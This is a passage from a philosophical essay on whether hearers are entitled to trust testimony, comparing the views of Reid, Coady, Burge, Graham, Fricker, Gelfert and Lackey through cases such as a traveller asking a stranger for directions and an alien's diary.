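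Shogenji handles the case of the traveller and the stranger in the same way. The traveller has never heard this man speak, so she has to assume that he means by "hotel" what other people mean by it. This assumption can also be a hypothesis, and she has confirmed it by finding that one interpretation fits a great many speakers who share a vocabulary and grammar.

If he is right, anyone who can understand testimony already has positive reasons to trust it, including young children, whose parents constantly name things in front of them. This would also undermine the third step of Reid's argument, which assumes that children have hardly any evidence about speakers. The evidence even helps to cause a child's belief, since she would not have understood what she heard without it. Coady's view of language is therefore compatible with reductionism about justification, because his argument gives hearers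 a reason to think that most testimony is true, and reductionists allow hearers to use that reason.

The argument may not succeed even as an argument about language. A critic of Coady imagines brains that have spent their whole lives in vats, receiving illusions of an ordinary world. They could teach one another a language because their words would match the illusions, even though what they said about the real world was systematically false, as they would discover if someone later connected them to it. One could reply that their words refer to things in the illusion, so most of what they said was true. But the case still suggests that learners only need speakers to agree with them about how things seem, even if what the speakers say is false.

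A more ordinary difficulty is that step 3 is too strong. A child learns words in situations where she can see what the speaker is talking about. Once she knows the words, other people can combine them into false sentences about things she has never seen, and the words keep their meaning. For example, people understand an astrologer who says that Saturn will bring them trouble at work, however often such statements are false.

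So even if most testimony is true, much of the testimony on a particular subject can be false. Suppose that 95 per cent of statements concern everyday matters and 98 per cent of these are true, while only 30 per cent of the rest are. Then about 95 per cent of all statements are true, which is surely enough for people to learn the language. But someone who believed every statement in the smaller group would be wrong 70 per cent of the time. Shogenji's evidence has the same limitation. Like the snow on the train, the fact that people learn to speak doesn't rule out that speakers are careful only about what their hearers can check.

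An anti-reductionist might answer that a hearer who knows nothing about a subject should go by the overall figure. That seems reasonable, but she would then be reasoning from a statistic, as reductionists recommend. Relying on the figure would also stop being reasonable once she noticed that the statement was of a kind that lacks the usual checks.

### Burge's argument from reason

Burge defended his Acceptance Principle in "Content Preservation" (1993). Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, pairs it with a similar principle that lets a hearer assume she has understood correctly. Under both principles, she does not have to prove her competence, as long as it is in fact reliable in normal conditions.

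Graham explains what this means in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*. Burge thinks the capacity to form beliefs has the function of producing true ones, and that we can judge anything with a function by whether it succeeds on a particular occasion, whether it works as well as it can in the circumstances, and whether it is reliable overall. A belief is entitled, for Burge, if the capacity behind it was working properly at the time and is reliable in normal conditions. The belief can still be false. A hearer who was too ill or distracted to follow what the man said would not be entitled to her belief, even if it was true.

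Normal conditions are those that explain how the capacity came to exist. We judge a heart by how well it pumps inside a body. For understanding speech, normal conditions include those in which human beings evolved language and those in which the individual learned her own, though Burge does not discuss them in detail. A hearer can leave normal conditions without losing her entitlement. If the traveller enters a district where everyone lies to visitors, and has no reason to suspect it, she is still entitled to believe what she hears. For Burge, this entitlement is more than freedom from blame, because she is using a capacity that generally leads to true beliefs, even though it does not in that district.

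With this framework in place, Burge argues for the principle in three steps.

1. Intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, because only a being with beliefs, intentions and reasons can present something as true.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because a being whose perception, memory and reasoning work properly will have mostly true beliefs in normal conditions, and will assert only what it is competent to assert.
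3. So intelligible speech is a sign of truth, and a hearer is entitled to accept it unless she has stronger reasons not to.

The signs are fallible, but Burge holds that we can know the connections between them a priori, by reflection and without observing how speakers behave. These connections would apply to a rational Martian as much as to a human being.

The obvious difficulty is that lying can be rational. Suppose a rival hotel pays the man in the street for each guest he sends. He has a good reason to give the traveller false directions, and they will be as intelligible as true ones. Burge replied that one of reason's functions is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. The liar may be acting rationally on the whole, but his practical aims conflict with this function, so he is not fully rational. A hearer with no special grounds for suspicion can presume that a rational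 speaker is not irrational in any respect, and therefore that he is sincere.

Burge supports this claim about reason by pointing out that evidence does not depend on what anyone wants. Graham gives the example of two scientists who will each win a prize if an experiment turns out in his favour. Once the result is in, the loser has the same reason to believe it as the winner. Similarly, a wife who ignores the evidence that her husband is having an affair is irrational in one respect, even if her happiness depends on not believing it.

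### Graham's three doubts

Graham's most serious doubt is that these examples concern what people have reason to believe, not what they have reason to tell others. He separates two functions that Burge treats as one. Reason may have the "impersonal" function of giving a thinker the truth whatever her interests are. Passing the truth on to other people whatever her interests are would be a further, "transpersonal" function. The losing scientist ought to believe the result, but nothing in the example shows that his reason has failed if he keeps quiet about it or lies.

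Asserting something is an action, and people decide how to act by weighing practical reasons. Graham borrows a comparison from the philosopher David Owens, in which a woman stays indoors to nap because she wants rest more than fresh air. Her decision is not at all irrational. The man with a commission to earn can weigh it against his reasons for honesty in the same way. He may be acting badly, but it is hard to see any mistake in his reasoning.

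Graham considers the reply, on Burge's behalf, that assertion differs from baking bread because an assertion expresses a belief, and beliefs ought to follow the evidence. He accepts this but observes that a speaker still chooses whether to express what she believes. Kant's view that immoral action is always irrational could perhaps rescue the argument, but that view would have to be defended first, and it is at least as controversial as the Acceptance Principle. Without that view, a speaker's rationality gives us some reason to expect competence but hardly any to expect sincerity.

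Graham also doubts that having a function guarantees reliability. A rabbit's alarm response has the function of detecting danger, but most of its alarms may be false. It persists because it works often enough to keep rabbits alive. Sperm have the function of fertilising eggs, and almost none of them do. So even if reason did have the function of telling other people the truth, it would not follow that it usually does so.

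Graham's remaining doubt is about competence. Much of what people say depends on what they have seen, so testimony can be reliable a priori only if perception is. Burge once thought it was, but had given up this view by 2003. Graham compares testimony with memory, which yields true beliefs only if the beliefs stored were true. Likewise, an honest speaker who is mistaken will pass the mistake on. Burge has suggested that reasoning might make up for this by correcting perception, and calls the matter a "complex and deep issue". Graham replies, fairly, that the argument has to settle this very issue.

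In 1993 Burge held that a hearer can sometimes know a priori that someone has made an assertion, and can gain a priori knowledge by accepting it. By 2011 he thought that both kinds of belief always rest partly on experience. According to Graham, he still holds that testimony is a priori reliable in normal conditions, and this is the claim the three doubts are about.

### A default that depends on the facts

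Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle and most of Burge's framework, but he bases the principle on contingent facts about human social life. He compares his position to believing that killing is wrong without accepting Kant's attempt to derive morality from reason.

His account of functions suggests how the entitlement might have arisen. A thing's function is an effect that helps explain why the thing exists. Hearts, for example, exist because they pump blood. Similarly, people have presumably kept the capacity to understand and believe speech because the beliefs it produced were true often enough to be useful. Our ancestors would have had little reason to go on listening to other people if doing so had usually misled them. This explanation partly replaces the role of God in Reid's account, since it shows why a natural disposition to believe might be a good one.

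But Graham's point about rabbits also applies here. The history shows at most that believing people was useful often enough, which might have been true even if many statements were false. To show that testimony is reliable, he has to add facts about what keeps speakers honest, such as parental concern and the wish for a good reputation. Burge would raise a further problem, because he holds that nature "does not care" about truth and that biological functions concern an organism's needs. Graham can answer that a person who wants to find water needs true beliefs about where it is. That answer is much weaker for subjects on which false beliefs would have done our ancestors no harm.

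Graham defended a different kind of default in an earlier paper, *Liberal Fundamentalism and its Rivals* (2005). Graham argues that it is a necessary truth that understanding someone's statement gives a hearer some justification for believing it. The hearer need only aim properly at the truth, by following the correct principles for forming beliefs, and speakers need not in fact be reliable. On the strong version of this view, the justification is enough for belief if nothing counts against the statement. Graham defends the weak version, on which it may not be enough even then.

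The weak version falls short of the presumptive right. It lets the traveller count the stranger's directions as a reason to go three blocks down the road, but leaves open whether she is justified in believing that the hotel is there. This seems close to what Reid meant by testimony's "native" authority. The weak version is easier to defend than the strong one, but a reductionist might ask how much difference it makes if the hearer still has to look for positive reasons before she can believe what she is told.

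### Which subjects the defaults would cover

| Argument | Default it would support | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Reid | A natural leaning to believe, with modest authority, which experience can override | Any, but with less force where people have learned to expect deceit |
| Coady | Trust in testimony taken as a whole | Firm support only for matters that language learners can observe |
| Burge | Entitlement to accept any intelligible statement, knowable by reflection alone | Any on which rational speakers are reliable in normal conditions |
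| Graham, following Burge's framework | The same entitlement, resting on facts about human society | Those on which people are in fact reliable in normal conditions |
| Graham, weak version | Some support for belief, which may not be enough | Any |

These defaults also differ in what could refute them. If researchers found that people say false things most of the time, even in ordinary conversation, Graham's later view would be hard to defend. His earlier view would be unaffected, because it doesn't require speakers to be reliable. Coady would have to conclude that the researchers had misunderstood what people were saying.

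All of these arguments fit the case of asking for directions. People have presumably asked one another the way for as long as there has been language. The speaker can see the street, and the hearer soon finds out if he was wrong. A stranger's article on whether AI may cause human extinction is a much harder case. Neither Burge nor Graham restricts the Acceptance Principle to familiar subjects, so the reader seems to be entitled to believe the writer as long as she has no grounds for doubt. But human beings evolved language, and she learned hers, in conditions where strangers seldom made predictions of unprecedented events. If reading such an article falls outside normal conditions, she keeps her entitlement only while she has no reason to think that it does. She might acquire such a reason just by noticing that nobody has yet been able to check a claim of this kind.

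## Fricker's demand that hearers assess the speaker

Another argument for the presumptive right starts from the shortage of evidence that Hume's critics complained about, and it needs no theory of language or reason. Fricker thinks this argument is implicit in Coady's early work, and she sets it out in *Against Gullibility* in order to reject it.

1. People can gain knowledge from testimony, and they often do.
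2. In general, a hearer cannot get independent confirmation that a particular speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people can gain knowledge from testimony only if hearers have a presumptive right to trust any speaker.
4. So hearers have that right.

Fricker accepts step 1 and denies step 2. She agrees that nobody can confirm single-handedly that testimony in general is reliable. But the traveller doesn't need to know that to decide whether to believe one man about one hotel. She needs evidence about him, and Fricker thinks hearers can often get such evidence without first taking the speaker's word for anything. Her local reductionism is the claim that this is possible, not that hearers always succeed.

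Fricker adds that general reliability would be the wrong thing to establish anyway. Even if most testimony were true, a hearer could have good reason to doubt a particular statement. A man who is notoriously inaccurate about most things may still be right about what he had for breakfast.

Fricker says this is only half of a refutation. If step 2 is false, the argument fails, but the presumptive right might still exist for some other reason, such as those that Coady and Burge give. She argues directly against the right on the grounds that false statements are quite common, especially on some subjects. If a significant share of the things of one kind lack some feature, she argues, it is irrational to infer that a thing has the feature merely because it is of that kind. The strength of this argument depends on how common false statements are, and Graham and Michaelian, among others, have questioned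 whether they are common enough to support it.

### What makes a speaker trustworthy

Fricker looks for a property of the speaker that the hearer needs evidence of, one that would let her infer "P" from "he said that P". The weakest candidate is the conditional "if he says that P, then P", which logicians count as true whenever P is true. The traveller who can already see her hotel's sign would therefore know that the conditional is true without knowing anything about the man. Fricker wants a property that depends on what the speaker is like.

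She settles on a definition with two parts. A speaker is trustworthy with respect to a particular utterance, in which he asserts that P, if and only if

- **sincerity:** he believes what he is asserting, and
- **competence:** if he were sincerely to assert that P on this occasion, P would be true.

The definition applies to one utterance at a time because a hearer can sometimes tell from a habitual liar's voice that this time he means what he says. It excludes a would-be liar who tells the truth by accident because he is mistaken about the facts.

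Fricker admits that, by her test for competence, anyone who sincerely asserts a necessary truth, such as a theorem, counts as competent, even if he guessed. The same seems to apply to facts that could not easily have been otherwise. Hotels rarely move, so a man who guesses correctly that the hotel is three blocks away would also count as competent. Fricker deals with theorems by restricting how the hearer may come to know that the speaker is competent, and she could presumably do the same for facts like the hotel's location.

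### A right to trust and a default within assessment

The most generous version of the presumptive right covers what Fricker calls simple trust, the attitude of a hearer who cannot conceive that a speaker might be wrong. She sets this version aside because she thinks knowledge requires being able to defend a belief, and a simple truster would not understand the defence. A more modest version covers only hearers who know that speakers can lie or make mistakes.

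Versions also differ over defeaters. The hearer might lose the right only when she has strong evidence against the speaker, or as soon as anything raises a doubt about him. She might have to look out for such evidence, or only respond to it if she happens to notice some. Fricker argues that a right that comes with a duty to look out for it is hardly a right at all, since the purpose of the right was to excuse the hearer from that work. So in her final formulation of the right, which she calls a right to believe blindly, a hearer may assume that a speaker is trustworthy "without any investigation or assessment" unless she is aware of strong evidence that he isn't.

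Fricker instead holds that a hearer must always assess the speaker, but may start from the hypothesis that he is trustworthy. For example, two travellers might ask the same man the way. One reads her phone while he answers and would not notice if he winked at a friend, but the other would. He does not wink, and both believe him. The presumptive right entitles both to believe him, but on Fricker's view only the attentive traveller is justified, because only she would have responded to a warning sign.

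This is what Fricker means by monitoring. It need not take any effort, and she thinks most people already do it to some extent. She does not expect anyone to vet a stranger as a security service would. The hearer need not be able to list the cues she responded to, as long as she can roughly defend her judgment, for example by saying that the speaker seemed perfectly normal and that she can usually tell.

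### Why the two defaults differ

Fricker thinks a hearer who monitors a speaker may take the speaker to be sincere unless she notices signs of deceit. This is because nearly all statements that seem sincere are sincere, and few people can deceive without showing it.

Fricker is stricter about competence because someone who is honestly mistaken usually looks just like someone who is right. The hearer may assume competence only on subjects where it is common knowledge that people are nearly always right. Fricker's examples are familiar objects in the speaker's surroundings, very recent events in his life, and basic facts about himself, such as his name and where he works. Fricker leaves the exact range open. On other subjects, the hearer should not believe the speaker without specific knowledge of his abilities and circumstances.

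| Situation | Presumptive right | Fricker |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday subject; an attentive hearer notices nothing wrong | May believe | May believe |
| Everyday subject; an inattentive hearer notices nothing wrong | May believe | Should not believe |
| Specialist subject; nothing seems wrong, but the hearer knows nothing about the speaker's competence | May believe | Should not believe |
| Specialist subject; the hearer has good evidence of his competence and notices nothing wrong | May believe | May believe |

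Fricker also considers a rival explanation of these defaults, that they follow from what it is to have beliefs at all, because we could not interpret someone as a thinker unless we took most of his beliefs to be true. She replies that such principles, if they exist, apply to an ideal interpreter who has all the evidence about a person, and don't automatically carry over to a hearer who has known him for half a minute. They would also allow a great deal of falsehood. In a society where people lied constantly, the defaults would lapse and hearers would learn much less from each other. But the language could survive, because people use language for much besides passing on information.

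So Fricker's defaults rest on contingent facts about people, as Graham's entitlement does. But Fricker's hearer has to know these facts, if only as part of an ordinary understanding of other people.

### Explanations and track records

Fricker thinks a hearer assessing someone outside the everyday range should mainly try to explain why this person is saying this now, and should judge his sincerity and competence from that explanation. She accepts that Hume's method of counting how often the speaker has been right can be useful, but she does not think it is the best method.

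Fricker imagines a friend, until now a reliable informant, who suddenly reports having seen flying saucers. The friend's record is a reason to believe the report, but the hearer will wonder whether her friend has gone mad, is joking, has been tricked, or really did see flying saucers. Past accuracy bears on each of these explanations, but the hearer needs to know more about her friend to choose well between them. In a note, Fricker cites Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expected food from the woman who had always fed it, until the day she killed it. Fricker says the woman's intentions would have surprised the chicken less if it had interpreted her.

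A more ordinary case shows the advantage. A mechanic has been right about your car twenty times out of twenty. He now tells you that a second-hand car is in excellent condition, and you know he is selling it. His record includes no statements from which he stood to gain so much. If you understand why he was accurate before (he knew about engines and wanted you to come back), you can see that his motive has changed even though he is as competent as ever.

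Fricker concludes that a theory of the speaker should override a mere extrapolation from his record when the two conflict. That is plausible when the hearer has good evidence for the theory. But a hearer can easily invent a motive for someone whose opinion is unwelcome, and a record is harder to explain away. A hearer who thinks the mechanic is a fool, but then finds him right twenty times in a row, should give up her theory.

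### What the traveller needs

The traveller may take the man to be sincere as long as she is paying attention and nothing seems wrong.

His competence is harder to settle. His statement would be an everyday report about familiar surroundings if the hotel were in front of him, but it is three blocks away, so whether he knows where it is depends on whether he knows the district. If he lives there, the location of a large hotel is probably close enough to the basic facts of his life to fall within the default, but not if he is a visitor too. So on Fricker's view the traveller seems to need some reason to think the speaker is local. The speaker might be walking a dog or locking up a shop, or might mention a turning that only a local would know.

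If she has no such reason, she should suspend judgment, though she may still walk three blocks to find out. Fricker also remarks that people are more inclined to check a speaker's credentials when much depends on the answer, and that a fuller theory would take this into account, but she does not develop the idea in *Against Gullibility*.

### Childhood and maturity

A three-year-old cannot assess speakers in this way. In 1994 Fricker suggested that children go through a stage of simple trust, and wondered in a note whether her theory was "unkind to children". Fricker (1995), in *Critical notice*, a review of Coady's *Testimony*, addressed this problem by distinguishing adults from young children. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, adults need positive reasons to believe what they are told, but young children who are still developing do not. A child who hears from her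 father that the stove is hot is justified in believing it, provided she has no reason not to. As she learns that people can lie and make mistakes, she becomes able to assess speakers, and from then on she needs positive reasons too.

The traveller's understanding of people includes much that she accepted on trust as a child, so many of her reasons rest in the end on testimony, which the encyclopedia's definition of reductionism rules out. Fricker's own requirement is weaker. To confirm a speaker's trustworthiness without circularity, she asks only that the hearer not rely on that speaker's own testimony. She sees no need to justify all testimonial beliefs at once from outside them. On the coherentist view she favours, people assess each belief in light of the rest of what they believe, including what others have told them.

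Graham, in an article about childhood testimony, doubts that this makes her a reductionist. He reads her as an anti-reductionist about children and a coherentist about adults. The dispute between reductionists and anti-reductionists presupposes that perception has priority over testimony as evidence, which coherentists deny. Anyone who is not a coherentist and accepts a presumptive right in childhood, he says, thereby accepts anti-reductionism in general.

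Graham seems to be right about the classification. If the adult's reasons rest partly on childhood trust, then Fricker has not reduced testimony to perception, memory and inference. But her practical advice doesn't depend on how her view is classified. She would still have an adult who hears a stranger's opinion on a specialist subject find some reason to think the stranger is competent, and an anti-reductionist would not require this.

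### Whether anti-reductionists can require monitoring

Fricker's charge of gullibility applies most clearly to a hearer like Sanford Goldberg's fictional Polyanna, who thinks the best of everyone and would believe a speaker whatever the warning signs. When her acquaintance Erika tells her something true, and there happen to be no warning signs, Polyanna believes it. Although Goldberg is an anti-reductionist, he agrees with Fricker that Polyanna is not justified in believing Erika.

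Goldberg and Henderson (2006), in *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, argued that an anti-reductionist can consistently hold that a hearer needs no positive reasons but must be sensitive to defeaters. In Goldberg's version, unconscious processes constantly compare what she hears with what she already believes, and a conflict prompts her to think again. Polyanna fails this condition, so an anti-reductionist can also call her gullible.

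Fricker (2006), in *Varieties of anti-reductionism about testimony*, replied by defining gullibility more precisely. Patrizio (2024), in *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals*, quotes her as saying that a gullible hearer follows a policy that "fails to screen out false testimony", in an environment where false testimony is common enough to matter. By this test, a duty to monitor may not be enough, because a hearer who only checks whether a statement conflicts with what she already believes will miss an honest mistake on a subject she knows nothing about.

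The dispute is also partly about words, since Fricker had already said in 1994 that a right to trust which includes a duty to monitor the speaker is not really a presumptive right. But the two sides can still disagree about what monitoring contributes. Anti-reductionists treat it as a condition on the hearer's right to rely on testimony, and hold that the testimony itself justifies the belief. Fricker counts the fact that the man seemed normal as part of the hearer's evidence.

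A rough calculation suggests that the traveller's noticing nothing wrong is weak evidence that a speaker is sincere. Suppose that 90 per cent of the statements she hears are sincere, and that something strikes her as wrong in 40 per cent of the insincere ones and 5 per cent of the sincere ones. If nothing strikes her as wrong, the probability that a statement is sincere rises from 90 to about 93 per cent. Most of her confidence comes from the initial 90 per cent, which reflects what she knows about people in general. These figures may overstate her ability to detect insincerity, because in experiments people detect lies little better than chance.

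In *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, Herbert (2025) argues that if reliability is all that matters, monitoring is unnecessary. If 90 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, someone who picks them blindfolded will mostly pick red ones. Inspecting each marble first might improve her results, but she can pick red ones reliably without doing so. Similarly, if most speakers are honest, a hearer who trusts everyone will mostly form true beliefs. If most speakers are not honest, Herbert thinks monitoring will not be reliable either.

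One could answer that monitoring is still more reliable than blind trust. Herbert accepts this for the sake of argument, but denies that knowledge requires the best available method. If Katya tells Fatima that she had pasta three nights ago, Fatima would be less likely to be wrong if she also checked the journal in which Katya records her meals, but she can surely know what Katya ate without doing so. Herbert concludes that anyone who thinks monitoring is necessary must appeal to something besides reliability, such as rationality.

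This is a more serious problem for Goldberg, who defends monitoring as part of a reliable process, than for Fricker, who said from the start that a hearer must be able to defend what she believes. Polyanna can't do that adequately. Herbert also assumes that all the marbles are in one jar. Fricker's point about competence is that there are many jars, with very different proportions of red, and that a hearer who doesn't know which one she is picking from should not trust the average.

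Patrizio defends anti-reductionism differently, by questioning whether avoiding error should matter so much. He compares Randy, who forms only one belief, which is true, with Pete, who forms a hundred, 99 of them true. Randy's method is more reliable, but Pete's seems better. If so, a policy of believing people by default might be worth some extra errors because it yields many more true beliefs.

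This works well against a reductionist who thinks we should believe almost nothing we are told, but Fricker's defaults already allow us to believe most of what people say. Suppose that of 1,000 statements, 950 are about everyday matters and 98 per cent of those are true, while 30 per cent of the other 50 are true. Someone who believed all of them would have 946 true beliefs and 54 false ones. Someone who believed only the everyday ones would have 931 true beliefs and 19 false ones, so she would miss 15 truths and avoid 35 errors. If 90 per cent of the other 50 were true, she would miss 45 truths to avoid 5 errors, and Patrizio's policy would look better. Which policy is better therefore depends on how accurate people are outside everyday subjects, and that will surely differ from one subject to another.

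### Gelfert's case against local reductionism

Axel Gelfert argues that local reductionism fails by its own standards. He has three objections.

The first concerns rejecting testimony. Fricker wants hearers to be discriminating, but Gelfert denies that her theory can explain why it is rational to reject testimony in standard cases. An example from Freschi (2013), in a blog post on Gelfert's work, may show the problem. A newspaper-seller says that today's paper costs fifty euros. His manner may be ordinary, and sellers know their prices, so a customer who assesses him finds nothing wrong. Fricker says that we should judge a speaker's trustworthiness before considering how incredible his statement is. She can reply that the customer has separate evidence about what newspapers cost, and that this outweighs the seller's word. That seems right, although much of that evidence probably came from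 other sellers.

This leads to his second objection, that local reductionists cannot reduce testimony to non-testimonial evidence because the two are not distinct enough. For example, people learn that salesmen exaggerate partly by being told so. Fricker can accept this because she is a coherentist, but she then has to give up reduction as the encyclopedia defines it.

Gelfert's remaining objection is that Fricker's position is unstable and liable to turn into Reid's. The two are hard to distinguish in everyday conversation, where Fricker's hearer believes what people tell her unless something seems wrong, and Reid's hearer is naturally ready to believe but restrained by experience. They differ more clearly on specialist subjects, where Fricker's hearer doesn't assume by default that speakers are competent, so the objection is less convincing there.

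Freschi has the more practical worry that life would become very difficult if we had to test everyone who told us something, including the woman who says where the underground station is and the colleague who describes his weekend. Freschi reports that Gelfert's solution is to accept testimony by default, because the best explanation of someone's saying something is usually that it is true, and to stop doing so when something arouses suspicion. Fricker also relies on explanation, and the monitoring she asks for takes little effort, so the two proposals would usually lead to much the same behaviour.

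### Whether accepting testimony is an inference

The objection that hearers believe what they are told without inferring anything applies to Fricker as well as to Lipton. Rudy-Hiller (2024), in *Testimony and inferential justification*, answers it with an example. Andrew is on his way to the dining hall when Sandra says, "Too late, Andrew." He immediately believes that the food has gone and the hall is closed.

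Rudy-Hiller applies a test from the philosopher Anna-Sara Malmgren. One belief probably rests on another by inference if a person must be justified in holding the second to be justified in holding the first, but not the reverse. Andrew's belief about the food passes this test. He must be justified in believing that Sandra said those words to be justified in his belief about the food, but he could be justified in believing that she said them without being justified in believing anything about the food. Yet he has not gone through an argument, and he would struggle to produce one, since it would need premises about Sandra, the setting and the conventions of conversation.

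Malmgren answers by widening the idea of inference, so that a belief can be based on mental states that the person cannot put into words and that may not be beliefs. Rudy-Hiller extends this to all testimony, including cases where the speaker states outright what the hearer comes to believe, but he does not conclude that reductionism is true.

He is right to stop there. Everyone agrees that the traveller's belief about the hotel depends on her being justified in thinking that the man said it was three blocks away. The two sides disagree about whether it also depends on her being justified in thinking him sincere and competent. Malmgren's test cannot settle that, because to apply it we would already have to know whether the traveller could be justified without the second belief.

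Smith (2023) goes further in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, arguing that a hearer's memories, concepts and other beliefs always help form her testimonial beliefs, and that anti-reductionists must therefore modify their view or give it up. They could reply that something can help produce a belief without being needed to justify it. Still, this work removes one objection to Fricker. She says that testimonial knowledge is inferential only in the sense that a substantial justification must support it, so it doesn't matter to her that hearers seldom notice themselves reasoning.

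### How much a stranger gives away

The traveller's case raises a simpler problem for local reductionism. If she may just believe the man, as many philosophers think, she seems justified without the reasons Fricker requires.

Tim Kenyon replies that a hearer who knows very little about a speaker can still draw on the context. The traveller can see whether the man is carrying a suitcase, whether he looked down the road before answering, and whether he seemed to recognise the hotel's name. She also knows that people who have no idea where a place is can easily say so. All of this bears on whether he is likely to be right, even though it isn't a record of his past statements. It also fits Fricker's own modest description of her requirement. In the University of Oxford's *Elizabeth Fricker*, a first-person profile, she asks for some empirical evidence of the speaker's trustworthiness, "albeit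 of a broad non-specific kind".

Graham points out that Kenyon addresses only how much evidence the traveller has. Kenyon does not show that this evidence is independent of testimony, and he does not discuss children. An account that requires complete independence therefore needs a further argument, but Fricker's does not, as long as the traveller's evidence doesn't come from the man himself.

Gelfert (2019), in *Beyond the 'Null Setting'*, doubts that we can settle anything with examples that simply stipulate that the traveller lacks even this kind of evidence. When philosophers describe a request for directions with almost no detail, readers fill in the rest from their own experience and outlook. A reader who pictures a friendly local in a quiet street will find the traveller's belief reasonable, and may not notice that she has supplied the traveller with evidence. Another may picture a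 crowded station where half the people are tourists. Gelfert observes that reductionists and anti-reductionists often agree about whether the hearer in such a case is justified, but each side insists that only its own theory can explain why. He recommends studying cases with enough context for readers to judge how reliable the speaker is, including some from literature and film.

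## Invented cases and Lackey's two-sided account

Philosophers still rely on bare examples despite Gelfert's doubts, and Jennifer Lackey has built a theory on them. She uses some of her cases to argue that a hearer with no grounds for doubt can still be irrational to believe what she is told, which would refute anti-reductionism. She uses others to argue that a hearer with excellent positive reasons can still lack justification, which would refute reductionism. She proposed her view, dualism, in *It Takes Two to Tango* (2006) and defended it at length in her book *Learning from Words* (2008).

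### The blogger and the alien's diary

Fricker offered a case against anti-reductionism in 2002. Someone comes across a website by chance and reads a post by an anonymous blogger, which she has no reason to doubt or trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that opponents of anti-reductionism think it would be irrational for her to believe the blogger, although the presumptive right allows her to.

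Almost everyone knows something about blogs, which weakens this case. An anti-reductionist can reply that the reader does have a defeater, because she knows that anyone can publish anything on a website and that an anonymous author loses little by being wrong. Whether people would believe the blogger also depends a lot on what he says. Most would probably believe him if he mentioned that it rained in Leeds this morning, but not if he announced a cure for arthritis.

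Lackey's best-known case removes this background knowledge. Sam is walking through a forest when he sees someone drop a book. He can tell from her appearance that she is an alien, but he knows nothing about her species or planet. The book looks like a diary in English. Sam reads in it that tigers have eaten some of the aliens who were exploring Earth, and believes this. Lackey stipulates that the book really is a diary in English, that its author is reliable, and that tigers did eat the explorers.

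She still thinks Sam's belief is irrational, and she explains why in an interview with Richard Marshall. Deceiving others might be normal among these aliens. Their language might be "Twenglish", which looks exactly like English but uses the sign for negation to affirm things. What looks like a diary might be their equivalent of science fiction. For all Sam knows, each of these possibilities is as likely as the alien being a reliable reporter writing in English, so he should suspend judgment. If Lackey is right, having no grounds for doubt is not enough to justify believing what one is told.

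If those four possibilities are equally likely and are the only ones, the probability that the alien is a reliable reporter writing in English is a quarter. But an anti-reductionist need not accept that they are equally likely. Burge meant his argument from reason to cover even rational Martians. Perrine notes that the philosopher Martin Kusch sides with Burge and thinks Sam has a defeasible entitlement to his belief. Still, Perrine, who defends anti-reductionism, agrees with Lackey that Sam does not *know* what happened to the explorers, so Lackey's verdict doesn't appeal only to people who already share her theory.

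Critics have also objected to the details of the case. People write many things in diaries that they do not intend as factual reports, and Kusch doubts that Sam is entitled to regard the alien as a person who could testify at all. Perrine thinks small changes, such as turning the diary into a captain's log, would fix these problems. In Lackey's second version, George meets an alien who tells him, in what sounds like English, that she had oranges for breakfast. Malagutti (2023), in *An a priori Shift in Non-Reductionist Accounts of Testimony*, considers this version stronger because it avoids questions about diaries and written testimony.

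### When good reasons are not enough

Lackey's cases against reductionism instead involve a hearer who has good reasons to trust an unreliable speaker. Suppose you have excellent reasons to trust a friend, and she tells you that a birdwatcher is highly trustworthy, especially about wild birds. For once your friend is wrong, and the birdwatcher is incompetent and insincere. He tells you that albatrosses have the largest wingspan of any wild bird. He is right, but he believes it only through wishful thinking. Lackey says that you are not justified in believing him, despite your excellent reasons for doing so.

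Palermos (2011), in *Dualism in the Epistemology of Testimony and the Ability Intuition*, describes a simpler case of Lackey's. Max has known Ethel for ten years and has very good grounds for thinking her reliable. During a personal crisis that nobody knows about, she tells him that someone has stolen her purse, though she has no reason to think so. By coincidence, someone did steal it earlier that day in a coffee shop.

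It seems clear that Max does not know that a thief took the purse, but less clear that he is unjustified in believing it. Palermos calls this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who described justified beliefs that were true only by luck and so did not count as knowledge. On that description Max's belief *is* justified, and a reductionist about justification has nothing to explain. Lackey's stronger conclusion requires that a fact hidden from Max can take away his justification as well as his knowledge. Externalists may accept this, but many other philosophers would not.

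Anti-reductionists face a similar problem when an incompetent speaker addresses a hearer who has no grounds for doubt. So Lackey thinks both sides must also require that the speaker's statement is in fact reliable.

### The creationist teacher

Lackey requires the *statement* to be reliable because she thinks speakers can pass on knowledge they do not have. Her main example is a primary-school teacher who is a devout creationist. The teacher does not believe that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, so she does not know it. But she researches evolutionary theory for her biology lessons and reports it accurately, and her pupils come to know where modern humans came from.

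On the traditional view, testimony passes knowledge along the way a line of people passes buckets of water to a fire. Nobody can pass on knowledge that she does not have, and the first person must have got it from a source other than testimony. Lackey's pupils, however, gain knowledge from a teacher who never had it. Her second example is a student who has been reading Descartes and now doubts so much that he no longer knows there is a café around the corner. If he tells a passer-by where it is and keeps his doubts to himself, the passer-by can know the café is there even though the student does not.

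These cases also raise a difficulty for Fricker, whose definition of trustworthiness requires a speaker to believe what she asserts. The teacher fails this test, yet she is an excellent source for her pupils. Even if they wrongly assumed that she believed the lesson, what they learned from her about human evolution would still be true.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that disputes of this kind often depend on whether the hearer in a proposed counterexample really forms the belief on the basis of testimony. One could say that the pupils are learning from the biologists whose work the teacher read, and that she only relays it, but that seems a strained description of children who believe something because their teacher said it. Still, the biologists did know where modern humans came from, and the student knew about the café before he started reading Descartes. So the cases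 count against the claim that every speaker in the chain must know, but they leave open a weaker form of the traditional view, on which somebody must have known at some point.

### A gullible hearer and a dishonest city

Two more of Lackey's cases concern hearers who respond poorly to reasons for doubt. One is a compulsive truster, much like Goldberg's Polyanna, and is so good-natured that he doesn't register evidence against a speaker even when it is right in front of him. The other is compulsively paranoid and reacts too strongly to possible grounds for doubt. Palermos reports that Lackey counts neither as justified in accepting what someone says, so she requires the hearer to be a reliable or properly functioning recipient of testimony.

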